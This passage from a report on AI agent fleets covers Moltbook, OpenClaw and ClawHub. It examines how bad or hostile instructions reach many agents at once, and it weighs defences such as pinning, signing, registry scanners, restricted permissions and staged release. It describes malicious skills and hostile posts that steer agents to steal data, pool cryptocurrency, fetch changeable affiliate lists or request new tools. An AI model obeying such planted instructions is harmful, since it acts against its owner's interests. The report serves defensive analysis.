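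Li used the reopening to test a method of distinguishing scheduled agents from those directed by people. The method scores each account by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by the average gap. A score below 0.5 suggests that the agent posts on a timer, and a score above 1 suggests that a person intervenes at irregular times. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the reopening, 87.7% scored above 1, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concluded that human-directed agents had returned first.

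The shutdown itself could have produced much of that difference. Suppose an agent makes 20 posts exactly four hours apart, except for one gap of 44 hours while the site is down:

- average gap: (18 × 4 + 44) ÷ 19 = about 6.1 hours
- standard deviation of the gaps: about 9 hours
- coefficient of variation: 9 ÷ 6.1 = about 1.5

A perfectly regular agent would therefore count as human-directed because it was active before and after the shutdown. Li describes no adjustment for this. Accounts that returned within six hours were probably more likely than others to have posted before the shutdown, so the gap would have raised their scores more often.

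The comparison figure is also out of date. The 36.9% matches the February 7 version of Li's paper, which covered 91,792 posts. The February 12 revision covers 226,938 posts and puts 54.8% of accounts above 1, which would narrow the difference. It also reports that 47.9% of accounts active from February 3 to 6 posted regularly, up from 9.2% before the shutdown, and attributes the rise to scheduled agents resuming before people did. This is the opposite of what Li concludes from the first six hours.

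Irregular posting is poor evidence that a human is posting. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 busiest accounts still active near the end of their study and found that 99 were irregular. The typical gaps between their actions were under four minutes, and one account acted 58,995 times with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which only a script could do. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) cites another study in which the four-hour heartbeat did not show up reliably in posting patterns.

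Li has stronger evidence about one apparent crowd. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of all the comments collected by February 5, and nearly all of those with a readable time came on that day. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Someone was almost certainly coordinating them with a script. Li suspects a single operator, though the revised paper reports that their comments were more varied than usual, which could mean that several people were involved or that the prompts were deliberately varied.

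Li also traced six topics that had made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness and a joke religion called Crustafarianism. None began with an account that posted at clearly regular intervals. This fits the idea that people prompted the posts, but it relies on the same doubtful timing score. In the earlier version, post content and owner profiles had seemed to support the score, but neither was significantly associated with it in the larger dataset.

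One of the six topics, the agents' humans, probably came from a suggestion in Moltbook's skill file that agents share something they had helped their human with. Before the shutdown, 17.2% of posts contained phrases such as "my human". Agents that have read the same file can look as though they have developed a common culture. But the file did not determine most of what they wrote, since only about 2.5% of all posts matched its suggested topics.

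### Would a mix of models respond independently?

An operator could try to make a fleet less uniform by running it on several companies' models. If each model misread different sentences, a badly worded page would rarely mislead them all. The best available evidence on whether they do comes from studies of wrong answers to test questions.

Different models often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often, but accuracy had a larger effect. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

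Kim and colleagues also simulated employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers had decided independently, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would have received no interview. With language models, around 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the agreement was not necessarily all error. But the effect on a fleet is similar, because many separate decisions about the same text come out the same way.

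*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how much independent information a group of models provides. Nine models assessed the same 1,000 items, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.391, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. The number of effectively independent votes is the number of models divided by 1 plus the correlation times the number of other models:

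- nine models: 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = about 2.18
- any number of models, at most: 1 ÷ 0.391 = about 2.56

All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. At the same correlation, a hundred models would provide the equivalent of fewer than three independent votes.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the risk that every model fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% expected from pairwise correlations. With so few cases, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and a mistake in the answer key would make every model appear wrong. Stronger models have appeared since, but their remaining errors may be even more alike if Kim and colleagues are right that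 more accurate models make more similar errors.

Choosing models from different families helps somewhat. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied 15 models from five families. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from each model's internal activity whether the model treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second kind of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

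Their formula for two models failing together explains why the gain can be small. If the models fail with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ (rho), then:

- chance that both fail = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first part is the overlap expected by chance, and only the second part depends on the correlation. A less similar model may also be less accurate, which increases the chance overlap.

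Suppose an operator runs 1,000 agents and each model has a 10% chance of misreading a new instruction page. In the mixed fleets below, half the agents use one model and half use another, and all agents on the same model read the page the same way.

| Fleet | No agents misread it | 500 misread it | All 1,000 misread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Two models, correlation 0.36 | 84.2% | 11.5% | 4.2% |
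| Two models, correlation 0.26 | 83.3% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| Two fully independent models | 81% | 18% | 1% |

In every row, an average of 100 agents misread the page. Mixing models makes a total failure less likely but a partial one more likely. At the correlation that Gorbett and colleagues measured across model families, mixing cuts the risk of losing the whole fleet by about two-thirds, compared with nine-tenths if the models' errors were independent. That reduction is useful, especially if losing every agent at once is much worse than losing half of them twice.

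The choice of models also affects the result. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) used the cooperative card game Hanabi. Four different Claude models jointly misread a teammate 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for copies of Claude Opus, even though the mixed group's members were less accurate. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that, among 38 models, those that produced their outputs in similar ways tended to fail together, and that groups chosen to avoid this similarity agreed on wrong answers less often. An operator would have to measure shared errors, and measure them again whenever a provider changed a model.

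None of these experiments tested whether different models follow the same bad instruction when they fetch it on a schedule. Zenity's laboratory trials came closer, with agents on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reacting in broadly the same way to the same posts. In MissClaw, even agents on the same model responded differently when their owners had given them different instructions.

Mixing models can help only when the models interpret or judge the instruction page differently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software that AI systems write and test, points out that using a group of models does not restore independence when the specification is wrong. A polling fleet's specification is its instruction page. If the operator publishes a mistaken instruction that is clear and looks harmless, agents on every model may understand it correctly and carry it out.

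## Protecting instruction channels for agents, 2026

Running a fleet on several models does little to protect it from a clear but mistaken instruction. Other protections check the instruction before it reaches the agents or limit what the agents can do with it. OpenClaw and its registry, ClawHub, already use some of these protections, while others are only proposals.

| Protection | State in late 2026 | Mistaken instructions | Many agents acting at once | Hostile takeover |
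|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning and change review | In use, but optional | Catches errors the reviewer recognizes | Spreads out when agents adopt a change | Keeps out a hostile change until the owner accepts it |
| Signed skills and tools | Proposed | No effect | No effect | Stops an intruder without the key, but not the keyholder |
| Registry scanning | In use | Catches some | Little effect | Catches some, especially known malware |
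| Restricted permissions | In use, with stricter tools in preview | Limits the damage | Limits what each agent can do, but not when | Limits the damage |
| Read-only instruction files | Recommended | Stops agents from copying the error into those files | No effect | Stops hostile text from lasting in those files |
| Staged release | Planned for some prompts | Limits the reach if someone notices the fault early | Makes the first burst smaller | No help if the attacker controls the release |

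### Pinning and change review

Pinning keeps a file at an exact version, usually identified by its hash, so that a newer version does not replace it automatically. The owner can compare the old and new text before deciding whether to update. OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*, a guide to managing skills from the command line, explains that owners can choose a version when they install a skill from ClawHub. OpenClaw also records hashes of the installed files, and by default an update will not overwrite a skill that someone has edited locally.

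Owners can also give up this control. A skill called Auto-Updater sets up a daily job that updates OpenClaw, under its old name Clawdbot, and every installed skill to the newest versions. According to the audit on ClawHub's *Auto-Updater Skill* page, the skill discloses this. But the job doesn't pin versions, check hashes or signatures, limit which publishers it trusts, or wait for someone to review changes, so later updates can install things the auditors never saw. It also continues after errors and doesn't restore the old versions, so a failed update can leave the owner with parts that don't work together.

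Updating everything at once exposes the owner to every publisher's mistakes and break-ins. Suppose an owner has skills from 20 publishers, and each publisher has an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of their account. The chance that at least one loses control in a given year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. ClawHub suggests that owners have the job notify them of updates, approve each one themselves, and keep backups.

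Reviewing changes takes time, though. If 20 skills each change once a month and each review takes ten minutes, the owner spends more than three hours a month on reviews. Many owners probably won't do it, and there is little sign that others do it for them. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) examined ClawHub's 65,175 listings in June and found that 77.86% had no stars and no comments. Of the skills whose text they could read, 85.06% mentioned at least one sensitive capability, such as running commands or using passwords. The 77.86% figure measures only visible attention, because people can read a skill without commenting, and a star doesn't prove that anyone read it.

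Pinning also assumes that the first version was safe. Openclaw Signet, a third-party tool, records the hashes of installed skills so an owner can detect later changes. According to the audit on ClawHub's *Openclaw Signet* page, the tool will treat altered files as genuine if someone records the hashes after a break-in. The tool also doesn't check its own files.

### Signed skills and tools

A changed hash doesn't show who made the change. A publisher's signature would, but ClawHub had not introduced signatures by June 2026. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) describe signing as the last step before publication and mark it "proposed, not yet implemented". They work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which are developing the process together.

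OpenClaw's October guide describes a command for verifying a skill, but the command gets its result from ClawHub's server. An intruder who controlled the server could supply both an altered skill and a false assurance that it was genuine. When ClawHub has confirmed where a skill came from, the result includes a link to the exact version of its source code on GitHub. An owner could compare the skill with that code, although the link also comes from ClawHub.

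ClawHub has made more progress with plugins, which are software packages that extend OpenClaw. OpenClaw's *Publishing* describes trusted publishing, in which GitHub's build service proves which project and automated process is sending a release. Publishers then don't have to store a long-lived access token like the one an attacker exploited in the Amazon Q incident, though they still need a token for a plugin's first release and for some later ones. If an attacker got a harmful instruction into the project itself, the release would still pass this check because it would come from the expected project.

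Several papers propose going further. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, from March 2026, lists a signing system with a public log of new skills as future work. Under *InterSAGE* (2026), publishers would sign both skills and the outside tools that agents use. When an agent installs a skill, its software would check the distributor's signature and add a second signature to confirm that the agent holds the skill and may use the capabilities it requires. Other agents could check these signatures before relying on the agent's skill.

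A valid signature wouldn't make a skill safe. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) compares trusting a skill because someone has signed and cleared it to assuming that a signed program contains no malware. It proposes that the human approval a skill requires should depend on how thoroughly someone has verified it. A person would approve every irreversible action for an unverified skill, but for a verified skill would approve only actions that go beyond its verified list of capabilities. This would reduce interruptions, but a harmful instruction that used only the listed capabilities could run without approval.

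Signatures also do little against an insider. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, proposes that agents act only after a separate component has verified their authorization. The book, by an engineer at IBM, presents a conceptual design and reports no experiments. The design's guarantee assumes that nobody has stolen the signing keys and that the checking component works. If an insider with authority to sign approved a malicious policy, both assumptions would still hold, and the agents would follow the policy. Requiring a second signature would help only if the second person refused to sign.

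### How well the registry's scanners work

In February 2026, after researchers found hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw announced a partnership with VirusTotal. ClawHub would send each new skill to VirusTotal, where antivirus tools would check its files and a language model would assess what the skill did. ClawHub would approve skills that looked harmless, attach a warning to suspicious ones and block malicious ones. It would also rescan every active skill daily. OpenClaw cautioned that the scans were "not a silver bullet", because a harmful instruction in plain language does not match any virus signature.

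From February to May, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two installed software that steals data from Macs. Another contained instructions for agents to pool cryptocurrency in its publisher's wallet before a coordinated token launch, so the harm depended on many agents acting together. Unit 42 did not say how many agents took part. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

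On June 1, OpenClaw announced that it was adding SkillSpector, a scanner from NVIDIA that looks for hidden instructions and excessive permissions. Every skill also received a Skill Card listing who published it, what it can do and what the scans found. SkillSpector's findings are only advisory. ClawScan, ClawHub's own system, makes the final decision, using a language model to weigh the scanners' results and information about the publisher.

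The scanners seldom flagged the same skills. Koc and colleagues compared VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a static scanner, which looks for dangerous patterns in text and code, on 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but all three flagged only 468. In the audit of Auto-Updater, for example, the static scanner found nothing suspicious, though other checks rated the skill a serious risk.

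Koc and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the scanners looking for different things, not to faults in them, but they measured only whether the scanners agreed. Xiong and Zhang had two reviewers judge 180 skills without seeing the scan results, and treated the reviewers' agreed judgments as correct. The weakest scanner caught about 22% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention, and the best caught about 61%. A majority vote among the scanners was also unreliable.

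The reviewers flagged any skill that deserved a closer look, a much broader category than malware, so these percentages do not measure how many malicious skills get through. The 180 skills also may not be typical of the registry, because they came from only 276 whose March versions the researchers could match exactly. Still, a scanner that misses two in five of the skills people would want to examine cannot replace human review.

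ClawHub has since changed its scanners. In July, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* page listed SkillSpector, VirusTotal and ClawHub's own risk analysis. By late November, OpenClaw listed A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, in place of VirusTotal. OpenClaw does not seem to have announced an end to the partnership, and VirusTotal may still have some unlisted role.

If VirusTotal is gone, ClawHub may have lost its best detector of ordinary malware. Of the 206 skills that ClawScan classified as malicious in the May dataset, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. A.I.G may fill the gap, but it searches agents' instructions for vulnerabilities and cannot inspect compiled Python code. ClawHub therefore rejects skills that contain such code until Tencent fixes a flaw in the scanner. This will exclude some harmless skills, but it prevents publishers from hiding code in files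 the scanner cannot inspect.

ClawHub's risk analysis follows the Agentic Skills Top 10, a list of common risks from the software security nonprofit OWASP. It mainly checks whether a skill's stated purpose matches what the skill does and the access it needs, so it can catch some honest mistakes, such as a publisher asking for far more access than the skill needs. It is less likely to catch an instruction that fits the skill's purpose but leads an agent to do the job badly.

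OpenClaw's download rules leave another gap. OpenClaw refuses to install a skill from an ordinary publisher if ClawHub has judged it malicious. If the skill only needs review, OpenClaw shows the findings and continues. Skills from official ClawHub publishers skip this check, so an attacker's skills would skip it too if the attacker took over an official account.

### Limiting what agents can do and save

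Restricted permissions can reduce the harm from an instruction that passes every earlier check. An agent with no access to a bank account cannot send a payment, whether a mistaken operator or an intruder asks for one. But skills normally run with all of the agent's credentials, according to *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026). NVIDIA's *NemoClaw for OpenClaw* page describes software that runs OpenClaw agents under privacy and security policies. NVIDIA still labels the software an early preview.

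VirusTotal recommends blocking an agent's internet access by default and allowing only the sites it needs. This might stop a Moltbook agent from uploading a private document to a stranger's server. But the permissions an agent needs for its ordinary tasks always allow some harm. The Moltbook agent still needs access to Moltbook, where it could publish the document in a post.

Asking the owner to approve new permissions doesn't fully solve this problem. Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, notes that a hostile post can steer an agent into requesting a new skill or tool. The owner then sees a request from their own agent and may grant it. OpenClaw offers a local install policy that can allow, warn about or block each new skill. After a warning, a person has to type a confirmation or use a command option that accepts the warning. Automatic installs can't use this option, but an agent that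 can run any command might, so the policy's protection depends partly on the agent's other permissions.

VirusTotal advises owners to make the files that define an agent's personality, rules and scheduled tasks "immutable by default", to monitor them for changes, and to review edits as carefully as code. If these files were read-only, an agent that fetched a hostile page could still follow the page's instructions during that visit, but it could not copy them into the files for later use.

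This protection conflicts with features that owners find useful. Agents need to write to their memory files to remember anything, and experiments have shown that false claims can persist there. OpenClaw's Skill Workshop also lets agents write and revise their own skills, and each change takes effect immediately, without approval. OpenClaw first saves the previous version so the owner can undo a bad change, but the agent may have already acted on the change before the owner notices it.

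### Staged release of instructions

Anthropic plans to release riskier changes to Claude Code's system prompt gradually. ClawHub instead keeps each new release out of search results and downloads until its automated checks have finished. Anyone can install a release once it passes, so the delay does not limit how many users a missed fault can reach.

The operator of a site like Moltbook would find staging harder than Anthropic does. It could send a new heartbeat page to 1% of agents, but it would see only what those agents did on the site. If the page led agents to delete their owners' email, activity on Moltbook might look normal, and the operator would then send the page to everyone. Staging also works only if the person releasing the page wants to limit the harm. An intruder who controlled the server could send a hostile page to the whole fleet at once.

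### What is different about instructions in ordinary language

A signature guarantees that every agent receives the same words, but not that every model will interpret them the same way. Given a signed instruction to clear out old mail, one model might archive last year's messages while another might delete everything the owner has already read, and both would be following the approved text.

Ordinary software packages often define precisely what they accept and return. *Towards an Agent Operating System* explains that skills have no such formal contract stating what must be true before the skill runs, what it will change, or what else it needs. The paper cites an experiment in which using a skill with an unsuitable model reduced task performance by 15%. That figure doesn't measure how often agents did something dangerous, but it shows that the choice of model can matter even when the text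 is the same. The paper proposes that each skill declare which models it works with.

Such a declaration could go out of date without anyone editing the skill. If a provider replaced the model behind an agent, the skill's hash and signature would still be valid, but the agent's behaviour might change. An owner who had tested the skill on the old model would have no new file to review.

Other instructions can also change the effect of an approved skill. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) notes that two skills installed together may have security properties that neither has alone. For example, one skill might save customer records to a folder, and another might publish everything in that folder. A reviewer who checked each skill separately could reasonably approve both.

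An approved file can also direct an agent to a page that changes later. Unit 42 found a skill that claimed to give advice on banks and investments. It told the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any financial question, and to use the links there, which earned the publisher commissions. The publisher could change the recommendations without releasing a new version of the skill. Pinning and signing the skill would have kept the instruction to fetch the list from changing, but not the list itself.

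Moltbook's entry in an agent's checklist has the same weakness. If Moltbook signed each version of its heartbeat page and agents checked the signature, they would reject changes made by an intruder without the key, but Moltbook could still change the page. If agents instead accepted only the exact page their owners had approved, Moltbook could not change it without the owners' consent, even to send an urgent correction.

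### When a channel crosses organizations

A company can apply these protections only to agents it controls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides deployments into three kinds according to who can enforce rules. The framework was written for the Australian government's industry department and published in August.

| Arrangement | Who governs the agents | Who can act on a bad instruction |
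|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organization controls them all | That organization can change or stop every agent |
| Federated governance | Several organizations follow agreed rules | Each can stop its own agents, but wider action needs cooperation |
| Open environment | Nobody has authority over them all | Owners, site operators and other providers each control only a part |

A tool server shows why the difference matters. It connects agents to an outside service, such as a payment system, and supplies written descriptions of how to use the service. Koc and colleagues note that agents may treat these descriptions as instructions, and that someone can change them later. Suppose 50 companies connect their agents to the same server, and its operator publishes a harmful description. A company that notices can disconnect its own agents within minutes, but it can't disconnect those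 of the other 49. Unless the companies have agreed on a way to warn one another, each may have to discover the problem separately.

Moltbook is an open environment, so nobody can repair its whole fleet. Reid and colleagues identify who can act on each risk and which risks nobody can act on. They leave it to governments to decide whether to fill those gaps, and their framework includes no new policy recommendations.

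### Central recall or local approval

People who favour central control want a provider to be able to withdraw a bad instruction, or stop the agents that follow it, without waiting for each owner. xAI, for example, could switch off Grok on X without waiting for its users. The best evidence for this view is that owners act slowly. In the 2009 browser study, far more people had the latest version when the browser updated itself than when they had to update it by hand.

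Recalling a skill is less effective. ClawHub can stop new downloads, but it does not necessarily remove copies already installed. Owners can delete a skill from their own machines with an OpenClaw command, but they have to know about the problem first.

A company that supplies an agent's model has more power, because without a model the agent cannot decide what to do next. But cutting off the model would not undo anything the agent had already done, or stop an ordinary program it had left running. It would also affect only agents that depend on that company. NemoClaw uses open-source models, which owners with suitable computers can run themselves.

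Supporters of local control reply that the power to stop every agent creates another single point of failure. A mistaken employee or an intruder could use it. If agents handled hospital appointments or payments, stopping them all might cause more harm than the instruction the provider meant to block. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed millions of computers because the company could send an urgent change to nearly all its customers at once.

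The best evidence for local approval and delay comes from hijacks that ended quickly, such as those of axios and cPGuard. Owners could probably have avoided these by waiting a day to update. An agent that polls every 30 minutes and follows whatever it finds leaves its owner no time to do this.

However, delaying updates also delays security fixes. Suppose attackers compromise 0.1% of unpatched agents every hour, and owners approve updates once a week. A fix released at a random time would wait 84 hours on average, and attackers would compromise about 8% of the agents in the meantime. The 0.1% rate is invented, but attackers are using AI to exploit newly published flaws faster.

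Approval also does little if owners agree to everything. An owner who receives several requests a day may stop reading them, and then the agents get updates late and without real review. Nobody seems to have measured how often owners of OpenClaw agents reject an update after reading it, which would help show whether approval is useful.

The central power to block updates is less dangerous than the power to send new instructions, because it gives an intruder much less control. If ClawHub wrongly blocks a new version of a skill, owners can usually keep using the old one, although this can still cause harm when the new version contains a security fix. But if a publisher wrongly changes a page that agents have orders to follow, the agents' behaviour changes without their owners doing anything.

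Official advice, including that of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, generally favours automatic security updates. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes them the default for products where they are suitable. Manufacturers must also give users an easy way to opt out and let them postpone updates temporarily. Under the text as adopted, most of the law's duties apply from December 2027.

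The Act also requires manufacturers to supply security updates separately from new features where this is technically feasible. That would let an owner accept fixes immediately and take longer to consider other changes. The distinction is harder to apply to instructions in ordinary language. For example, an instruction never to share files with strangers could stop a leak, but could also stop an agent from sending a new customer the invoice its owner asked for.
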